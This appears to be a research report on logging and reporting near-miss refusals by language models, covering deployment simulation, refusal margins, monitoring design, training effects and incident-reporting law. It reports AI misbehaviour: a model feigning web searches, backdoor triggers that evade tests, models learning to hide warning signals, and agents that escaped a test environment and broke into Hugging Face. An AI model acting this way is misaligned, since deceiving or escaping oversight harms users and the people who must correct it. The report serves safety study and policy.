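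In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but a few were much worse. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of no more than about a factor of 2.5.

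Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent in each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, traditional tests won't detect near misses that occur in ordinary use.

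Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The forecasts were far worse for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which rarely appear in the old conversations.

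All of these forecasts use bad responses to predict more bad responses, so they only partly test the early-warning argument. They show that resampling old conversations can reveal a new model's failures before users encounter them. Williams and colleagues did not study whether a fall in refusal margins would have given the same warning, or an earlier one.

### Margins as a sign of drift

An earlier warning would be valuable because counting harmful answers reveals changes in a model slowly. Suppose an update raises the compliance probability of a request from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the developer samples 300 responses, there is a 74 percent chance that all are refusals. A refusal margin might reveal the change from a single response.

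A company can weaken a model's refusals just by changing how it runs the model. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Companies can make these models faster by using fewer experts per token, and they usually check only that the models are still accurate.

Potraghloo and colleagues ran nine models with about two-thirds of the normal number of experts and added a known type of instruction that discourages refusal. The share of harmful requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent, while its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two percentage points. Two of the other models also became significantly less safe, and two became safer. A developer therefore can't assume that such a change will weaken refusals, or that an accuracy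 test will detect the weakening if it happens.

Nearly all of the extra harmful answers came from changes at the start of the response. When the software used all the experts to read the request and write the first token, at most 0.9 percentage points of the increase remained. An early-token margin measures the same part of the response, so it is a plausible way to check for drift.

Small margins may also predict later failures because a smaller change to the model can reverse the refusal. Suppose the developer uses greedy decoding, and the top refusing word's score leads the top answering word's by 0.5 for one request and by 6 for another. A change that moves the scores by 1 could reverse the first refusal but not the second. A larger update might reduce the second lead from 6 to 2, which would leave the refusal rate unchanged but make it easier for the next update to reverse that refusal.

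Evidence that this happens in practice is missing. Potraghloo and colleagues counted changed answers but did not report whether the refusals that failed had started with small margins. Fine-tuning is an equally important case because, as *Self-Jailbreaking* found, even training on harmless tasks can lead a model to justify harmful answers. No published study appears to follow refusal margins through fine-tuning and check whether they shrink before the refusals fail.

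A developer could run that study with fairly few resources. They would record the margins for a fixed set of harmful requests at several points during training, resample the responses at each point, and test whether a falling margin at one point predicts more harmful answers at the next. Resampling is necessary because training can shift a model's scores without changing its behaviour.

### Attackers and failures without a precursor

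The main objection to the early-warning argument is that it was designed for accidents, while many of the worst uses of a model would be deliberate. Attackers look for requests that work, so the rate of near misses in ordinary traffic may be of little use in predicting what they will find. Unlike faulty generators, attackers also adapt to precautions. If a developer fixes the weaknesses recorded in its log, they can look for others.

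Attackers may not leave any near misses, because they could develop an attack against an open model on their own computer and send it to a commercial model only once it works reliably. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume real requests resemble the test requests, and that adversaries may break this assumption by adjusting their requests to the model.

Some failures may have no precursor even without a skilled attacker. For example, someone could tamper with a model's training so that it answers any request containing a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the model could refuse every time, with large margins and nothing unusual in its reasoning. Resampling would not reveal the problem, because the tests don't include the phrase.

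Supporters of near-miss tracking can reply that a warning system can be useful without catching everything. Many attackers work by trial and error on the product itself, and their failed attempts are evidence the system can use. In the study by Jones and colleagues, a model generated the requests to elicit harmful information, so the forecasts cover attackers who try many requests without learning from the results.

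An attacker who does learn may be easier to spot. Suppose their first attempt has a compliance probability of one in a million, a later one has one in 10,000, and the latest has one in 100. The attacker probably sees only refusals, but a developer with access to token scores or activations could see that each attempt is closer to succeeding. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest compliance probability during live use to catch this pattern. The estimate would have to use little enough compute to run on every request, and the monitoring would miss anyone who had perfected the attack elsewhere.

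The objection does refute the stronger claim that a model with few near misses must be safe. It also shows why developers need to search deliberately for failures as well as forecast them. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping adversarial tests alongside their simulation because a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

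## What a near-miss log should record and how it can be used

An early warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations using AI need easy ways to report near misses, and fixed routines for turning the reports into new tests, revised policies and product changes. For refusals, a developer could do this with a near-miss log, a structured record of each near-miss refusal, the evidence for it and what the developer did about it. No AI developer appears to publish such a log, so anyone designing one has to borrow from methods built for other purposes.

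### From detection to retest

The work falls into six steps:

1. Screen every refusal of a harmful request with a signal that costs almost nothing, such as a token margin or a refusal probe.
2. Resample the requests that the screen flags, under the original settings, and have a judge label the new responses.
3. Have people read the responses the judge labelled harmful, starting with the most severe.
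4. Group the confirmed cases by cause.
5. Fix the cause, which may lie in the model, in its standing instructions or in a filter.
6. Retest the new version.

The first three steps form a cascade, like the ones companies already use to filter traffic. The developer first needs to know which refused requests were harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes monitors that mostly flag requests the model refuses anyway. Such monitors add little protection, but they would give the developer a list of refused harmful requests.

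The judge in the second step may refuse to label some responses. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model gave usable labels for 192 of 200 items. For the other eight, it wrote a refusal or a message of support, such as encouragement to seek crisis help. All eight were among the 22 items marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so more than a third of that group had no usable label. Unlabelled responses should go to a person, because dropping them would remove some of the most serious cases from the log.

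### One day of refusals

Suppose a model refuses 10,000 harmful requests in a day, and 200 of them have a compliance probability of at least 1 percent. The screen catches 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The developer then samples 300 new responses to each flagged request.

| | Compliance probability of 1% or more | Below 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
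| Requests the screen flags | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| New responses | 54,000 | 147,000 | 201,000 |

Resampling all 10,000 requests would take three million responses, so the screen saves about 93 percent of the work. If a request has a compliance probability of exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

and it is higher for the other real cases. The developer would therefore expect to find at least 171 of the 200. The screen misses 20, and resampling misses nine at most, on average.

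Nearly three-quarters of the new responses go to requests below the 1 percent level. The number of new responses therefore depends mostly on the screen's false flags and very little on its catch rate.

| Change to the example | Requests resampled | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 201,000 |
| The screen catches all 200 real cases | 690 | 207,000 |
| It wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 278 | 83,400 |
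| It wrongly flags 10% instead of 5% | 1,160 | 348,000 |

Finding rarer answers takes far more responses. To find requests with a compliance probability of 0.1 percent just as reliably, the developer would need about 3,000 responses per request, or two million in all, even if the screen flagged no more requests. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling might reduce that by a factor of 10 to 20.

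Reviewing the flagged responses would also take a lot of people's time. The 180 real cases would produce at least 540 harmful answers, and a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 would add about 200 false flags. Reading them all at a minute each would take more than 12 hours. Reviewers could stop after confirming a few harmful answers per request, but they can't skip the reading, because that judge would flag at least one response in about 127 of the 490 false cases even if the model had refused every time.

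Review can also become a formality when staff lack time. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch, though they present these measures as illustrations that nobody has validated across settings. The developer could also test the screen by planting requests whose compliance probability it already knows. Checking refusals the screen passed over is slow, because a random 500 of them would contain only about one of the 20 missed cases, and resampling those 500 would take another 150,000 responses. But planted cases only test for kinds of near miss the developer already knows about, so it is still worth checking a small random sample every day and combining the results over months.

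Kasneci and Kasneci also list the rate of near-miss reports as an indicator of how well an organisation corrects its errors. In this log, that rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If engineers improved the screen until it caught every real case, the expected count would rise from 171 to 190 even if the model stayed the same.

### What each record should contain

The table shows one invented record, for a variant of the bank email request in which the user says the email is for staff training.

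| Field | Invented entry | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, build 14 | Another build may behave differently |
| Settings | Temperature 1, standing instructions version 9, no tools | They change the compliance probability |
| Context for replay | Encrypted copy of three messages, deleted after 30 days | Nobody can resample without it |
| Kind of evidence | By chance, from resampling | A near miss by input or by process needs a different check |
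| Screening score | Refusal probe version 2, before the first token: 0.45 | Shows whether the screen's scores match the outcomes |
| Result and uncertainty | 6 harmful answers in 300, or 2% (95% interval: 0.7% to 4.3%) | Separates a real change from chance |
| Judge | Judge B, version 3; a person confirmed 6 of its 7 flags | A new judge can change the count |
| Severity | Moderate | Decides what to fix first |
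| Barriers that held | The model refused; in replay, the filter stopped 4 of the 6 answers | Shows what stood between the answer and the user |
| Cause | Accepts an unsupported claim of staff training | Links the case to others with the same fix |
| Action | New training examples; named owner; retest on build 15 | Shows whether anyone acted |

The result and the barriers together show how often harmful answers would reach users, which is the number that matters most to them. Two of the 300 answers would have passed both the model and the filter. If users send 500 such requests a month, about three harmful answers a month would reach them.

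A model's name and a date are not enough to identify its settings. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI had updated the standing instructions and made other adjustments during that time, so the researchers could not separate the causes.

Each log entry should also name the judge that actually ran, including its version. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* used one judge that its software loaded by name, without fixing the version, and another that ran on GPT-4o mini, with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as a fallback. With such a setup, two neighbouring entries in a log could come from different judges.

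For the cause, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same failure mode if the same specific measure would detect or prevent both. A scam email and a fake invoice that both got through on the claim that they were for staff training would form one group, because one set of training examples could plausibly fix both. A request that the model nearly answered because it was in Yoruba would go in another group. Sorting this way might reduce 171 cases to a dozen problems that engineers can work on.

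The same instructions require the cause to be a concrete defect rather than the failure to detect it, so "the filter should have caught this" would not count. Each group also needs a confidence score and one to three word-for-word excerpts from the record. Exact quotation makes it harder for a model doing the sorting to invent evidence. In a near-miss log, however, the best excerpt may be a dangerous instruction or a detail from somebody's private life.

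### Keeping the harmful text contained

Resampling on the example day would produce at least 540 harmful answers that would not otherwise exist. On the most dangerous subjects, the software could delete each response as soon as the judge has scored it, keeping only the score. Nobody could then check the judge's work on those subjects, so the developer would have to rely on how it performs on milder ones. Some requests should not be resampled at all. Generating sexual material involving children can itself be a crime, so for those requests the log should hold only the refusal and its screening score.

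Most staff who use the log don't need the full text. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, removed procedures, materials, ways around safeguards and anything else that could help someone do harm from its published examples. It kept the model's identity, a prompt identifier, the type of failure and the harmless context. A developer could give engineers similarly redacted records and store the encrypted originals separately for a few reviewers.

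Even a redacted log is sensitive, because it lists the harmful requests that a model is most likely to answer. A thief could repeat a listed request until the model answered it, just as a tester can. If the model answers a request 1 percent of the time, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

Agents' tasks are harder to replay because live tools could send the email or delete the files. Williams and colleagues warn that such a test could cause the harm it is meant to forecast. They instead had another model imitate the tools. The imitation became much more realistic when that model could see the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. Without these aids, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time.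 With all of them, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. An agent's replay context therefore has to include much more than the conversation.

### Users' data and what developers keep now

Developers publish how long they keep conversations to look for misuse. The limits below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. An API is the interface that lets a customer's software use a model.

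| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, business customers | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, longer if flagged |
| Claude consumer chats flagged for breaking the rules | Text; safety scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |

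These logs exist to catch users who break the rules, and none of the policies mentions refusal margins or resampled responses. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the closest published practice to a near-miss log, but it reports only overall rates.

A company may also need new terms before it can reuse this data. Google uses its Gemini API logs solely to enforce its policies, and resampling a customer's request to study the model arguably falls outside that purpose. Google's terms for what it calls frontier models on its cloud service are broader and allow it to log prompts and responses to ensure that customers use the models safely.

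Short retention also makes retesting harder, because the original request may be gone before the next version of a model arrives. Anthropic keeps the scores of flagged consumer chats for longer than the text, and a near-miss log could do the same, but the developer can't rerun a request from its score alone. The developer could write a replacement request with none of the user's details. But Angell and colleagues found that a paraphrase can change the compliance probability by orders of magnitude, so the developer would have to resample both versions before deleting the original, and keep the replacement only if it behaves the same way.

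Anthropic's rules for its most capable models are a reasonable pattern for controlling access to a near-miss log. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and every access goes into a tamper-proof log.

Some business customers, especially in regulated industries, want the developer to keep none of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models in June 2026 because, it said, some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker tries hundreds of near-identical wordings until one gets an answer. This would appear in a near-miss log as a burst of almost identical refusals. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI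 previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead describes software that looks for patterns across conversations held in storage that the customer controls or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud and sends the flags to them. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable with zero retention for internal work (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

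With only a category and a severity, a developer can count near misses but not replay them. The screen could still run for these customers, since token scores and activations exist while the model is handling the request. The developer could then keep only daily totals. Resampling would have to happen during the request or inside the customer's own storage, and a bank is unlikely to want 300 attempts at a harmful answer in its cloud account.

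The log would therefore describe some users much better than others. Williams and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's business and API traffic, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. A near-miss log with the same gaps could look reassuring while the model was failing in software built by other companies.

### When to train on logged cases

The obvious use for a confirmed near miss is as a training example, but the developer needs permission to train on it. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, Anthropic makes the same promise for enterprise data, and Google bars any training on its abuse logs. Developers will often have to write new requests that produce near misses for the same reason, and train on those instead.

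Suppose a model leans towards answering in 10 percent of its traces and gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of a set of requests. In training, the developer could penalise either the harmful answers or the leaning. These are invented results for each choice.

| | Before | After penalising harmful answers | After penalising leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that lean towards answering | 10% | 3% | 1% |
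| Harmful answers | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |

Anyone who looked only at the traces would prefer the second method, even though it has only taught the model to hide the signal. According to the report Cheng quotes, this partly happened in Google's training run. The safest rule is to train on the model's final behaviour and keep margins, probe scores and judgements of the trace out of the reward.

A rule like this needs software to enforce it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. A developer that keeps detector scores where the training code can read them should expect someone to connect the scores to training by mistake.

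Using a detector to choose the training examples, as Yin and colleagues did with the refusal cliff, puts less pressure on the model to hide anything, but it can still make the detector an unreliable measure of progress. In the worked day, the screen found 180 of the 200 real cases. If training fixed only those 180, the screen would find no near misses, although 20 remained. The developer therefore needs at least one held-out detector that is not used to set the reward, choose examples or decide when to stop training. Resampling a random set of refusals is the best candidate because it measures the behaviour directly.

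### The cost in needless refusals

Training on near misses can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless phrases within the harmful training requests, which the model also learns to treat as reasons to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds that training on one request changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally. In its experiment with a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent in the early and middle stages of fine-tuning.

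Near misses may be especially risky examples because many of them probably resemble requests the model should answer. A security trainer who asks how to recognise a scam email uses much the same words as someone who wants to write one.

The wording of the training examples may help reduce needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the reason for it. Training on the reasons alone reduced needless refusals and rarely reduced safety. For a logged request for a phishing email, the training example might then explain that the email would trick people out of their bank details, but leave out "I can't help with that".

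In this invented example, the developer trained the model on half the requests in the staff-training group and held back the other half. The retest has to cover both halves.

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, requests used in training | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers, requests held back | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Refusals of similar harmless requests | 4% | 12% |

The improvement carries over, though less strongly, to requests the model did not train on, so the model has not merely memorised the examples. But it now refuses three times as many harmless requests, so the developer should revise the fix before releasing it. This test needs several wordings of each harmless request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups paraphrases with the same intent and measures how often a small change of wording turns an answer into a refusal, which would reveal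 needless refusals that a single wording misses.

The old version needs new samples too. A request enters the log because it produced a harmful answer, and some requests that rarely produce one will do so by chance. If the true compliance probability is 0.1 percent, there is a 26 percent chance of at least one harmful answer in the first 300 responses and a 74 percent chance of none in the next 300. Without new samples from the old version, the developer would credit the fix with an improvement that would have appeared anyway.

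## What current rules require developers to report

Keeping a near-miss log is voluntary, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report certain events to the authorities. These are nearly always events that have already harmed someone. None of these laws requires developers to report a refusal because the model almost gave a harmful answer.

### Incidents and hazards

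The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions other governments often borrow, distinguishes between AI incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm or infringed human rights (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). The OECD's 2024 definitions use "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

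Under the OECD's definitions, a near-miss refusal is at most a hazard. If a model would write the fraudulent bank email one time in 100, it is plausible that someone will eventually get the email, send it and steal money. The OECD gives no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether one time in 10,000 would be enough to count as a hazard. The definitions aren't binding, and a blocked answer that counts as a hazard under them could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, which also covers near harm.

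### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or injury.
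- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category includes events without harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Risks from information that is already public in a similar form don't count.

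If a model gives a user working instructions for a chemical weapon but the user never acts on them, the developer does not appear to have to report it, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. A case where the model almost gave those instructions but refused is even further from the threshold for reporting.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not extend the duty to near misses.

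Other parts of the law could reveal near misses indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a developer resamples a model's answers to requests about weapons as part of an assessment, the summary could include the results.

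SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break this rule by claiming that its model never helps with biological weapons when its own log showed a 1 percent compliance probability, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a near-miss log could be part of their evidence.

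An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer who voluntarily reported a near miss would not have to include the compliance probability or the number of responses sampled. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised information about them once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary.

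### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. It covers the same size of model as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a deception category and a 24-hour rule that closely match California's. The ordinary deadline is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

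The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items for a report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The state's new AI office can issue regulations that could add detail to these duties.

An earlier version of the act, which legislators passed in June 2025 and replaced in 2026, covered more events that caused no harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this version included certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a critical failure of technical controls or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. A long filter outage might have qualified, but a near-miss refusal probably would not have, because the model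 did refuse.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws share their scope and definitions, but that Illinois also requires audits.

The threshold of 10^26 training operations excludes many of the models in published research on near misses. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than a hundredth of that, so even its harmful answers would fall outside these reporting duties. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on their tools and how much they do without supervision.

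### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

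- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Act, a single death can be enough to require a report, whereas a catastrophic risk in California has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. But the Act still requires a harmful outcome, which a refusal doesn't produce.

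The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
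| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused an event to report it, but the event must have actually happened.

The Code does mention near misses elsewhere. If a near miss suggests that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, the developer should reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages those risks. A near miss on a request for help making a biological weapon could therefore require a reassessment but not an incident report.

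### China

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closest to covering blocked answers. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating or transmitting it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities. The duty doesn't depend on harm, and the wording doesn't require that a user saw the content. Providers therefore arguably have to report illegal answers that a filter stopped, although reporting every such answer from a popular chatbot would be impractical.

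The measures also require providers to act against people who use the service for illegal activity, keep records and report the activity. A request for a fraudulent email could lead to a report even if the model would refuse it every time, because the report would concern the user's conduct. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set reporting deadlines measured in hours but cover events that have damaged networks, data or services.

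### The federal steps of October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

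A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer says the task force's concerns include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). But the task force's demand is not a statute, and it is unclear whether a failed jailbreak would count as an incident.

The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.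 A control near-miss is an event that did not become such an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The word "uninstructed" excludes most near-miss refusals. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the operator or an adversarial source directed it. A model that writes a scam email at a scammer's request is therefore acting on instructions, so almost writing the email isn't a control near-miss.

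If an agent instead considers breaking out of its test environment and decides against it, but goes ahead in one in 20 resamples from that point, that would plausibly be a control near-miss. The same methods for measuring how close a model came to causing harm could therefore help developers follow this guidance, even though it doesn't cover ordinary refusals.

The guidance recommends that developers set criteria and severity scores for near misses and build ways to stop an agent quickly when they detect a near miss. According to Hoefer, it also creates channels for sharing near-miss information with the three agencies.

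SB 53 allows California to designate a federal law or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. Following the October practices could satisfy the state's rules only if California designated them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California found the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

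The law's definitions make that result unsurprising. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, but there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The deception category would have been the most likely to apply, but it would have required evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

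OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The break-in seems to fit the Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches, although a company might also notify the authorities as a precaution. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Under the federal practices published three months later, the break-in would probably count as a control incident because the agents went beyond the limits of their test without being told to.

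An event below the reporting threshold can still have legal consequences. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but by then had asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The case also shows a weakness in SB 53 as a source of information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as intended to produce evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. With a reporting threshold high enough to exclude a real break-in at another company, the law will produce little evidence about failures that stop short of harm.

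### Three cases under each rule

The table applies the rules to three invented cases. In the first two, the model refuses but had a 1 percent probability of complying. In the third, the model gives a harmful answer, but a filter blocks it before the user sees any of it.

| Rule | Refused request for a scam email | Refused request for a mass-casualty weapon | Harmful answer stopped by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
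| California, and New York from January 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable, but may affect published risk assessments | Not reportable |
| EU Act and Code | Not reportable | Not reportable, but may require a reassessment | Not reportable, but may require a reassessment if severe |
| China's generative AI measures | Only the user's conduct may be reportable | Only the user's conduct may be reportable | Arguably reportable if the content is illegal |
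| White House demand | Unclear, probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition if the user asked for the answer |
| OECD definitions (not binding) | Possibly a hazard | Probably a hazard | Probably a hazard if the answer was dangerous |

None of these rules sets a compliance probability above which a refusal becomes reportable, and none has an equivalent of the US nuclear regulator's one-in-a-million threshold for precursors. To apply such a threshold to the weapon request, a developer would also need to estimate the chance that someone could use the answer. If one recipient in 1,000 could use it to cause mass casualties, the chance per request would be

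$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. The second number is invented, and a real estimate would be very uncertain. But under the American and European laws, even a much higher figure would not make the refusal a reportable incident.

### How many countries have rules on near misses

The closest thing to an international count is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing". Because the indicator combines the two, a country could do well on it mainly by having rules for reporting actual harm, so even fewer may require developers to report near misses. The assessment also covers AI risks in general and does not measure refusals separately.

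## Whether near-miss refusals should be reported

No current law requires developers to report near-miss refusals. Several researchers want reporting rules to cover near misses of some kind, but for refusals "reporting" could mean any of four things:

1. Internal logging only: the developer keeps a near-miss log and shows it to nobody outside.
2. Aggregate rates: the developer gives overall figures to a regulator, or publishes them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.
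3. Confidential sharing: developers tell each other about particular cases.
4. Public case reports: the developer publishes an account of each case.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to confidentially share threats, exploitable flaws and worrying capabilities. A near-miss refusal about a biological weapon could plausibly count as an exploitable flaw, but it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

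### The case for reporting

Outsiders can't see how close a model came to answering a request it refused. Companies show customers few token scores, if any, and no activations. A researcher could send the same request many times to see how often the model answers, but sending hundreds of requests about weapons might get the account closed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, under threat of a ban or legal action.

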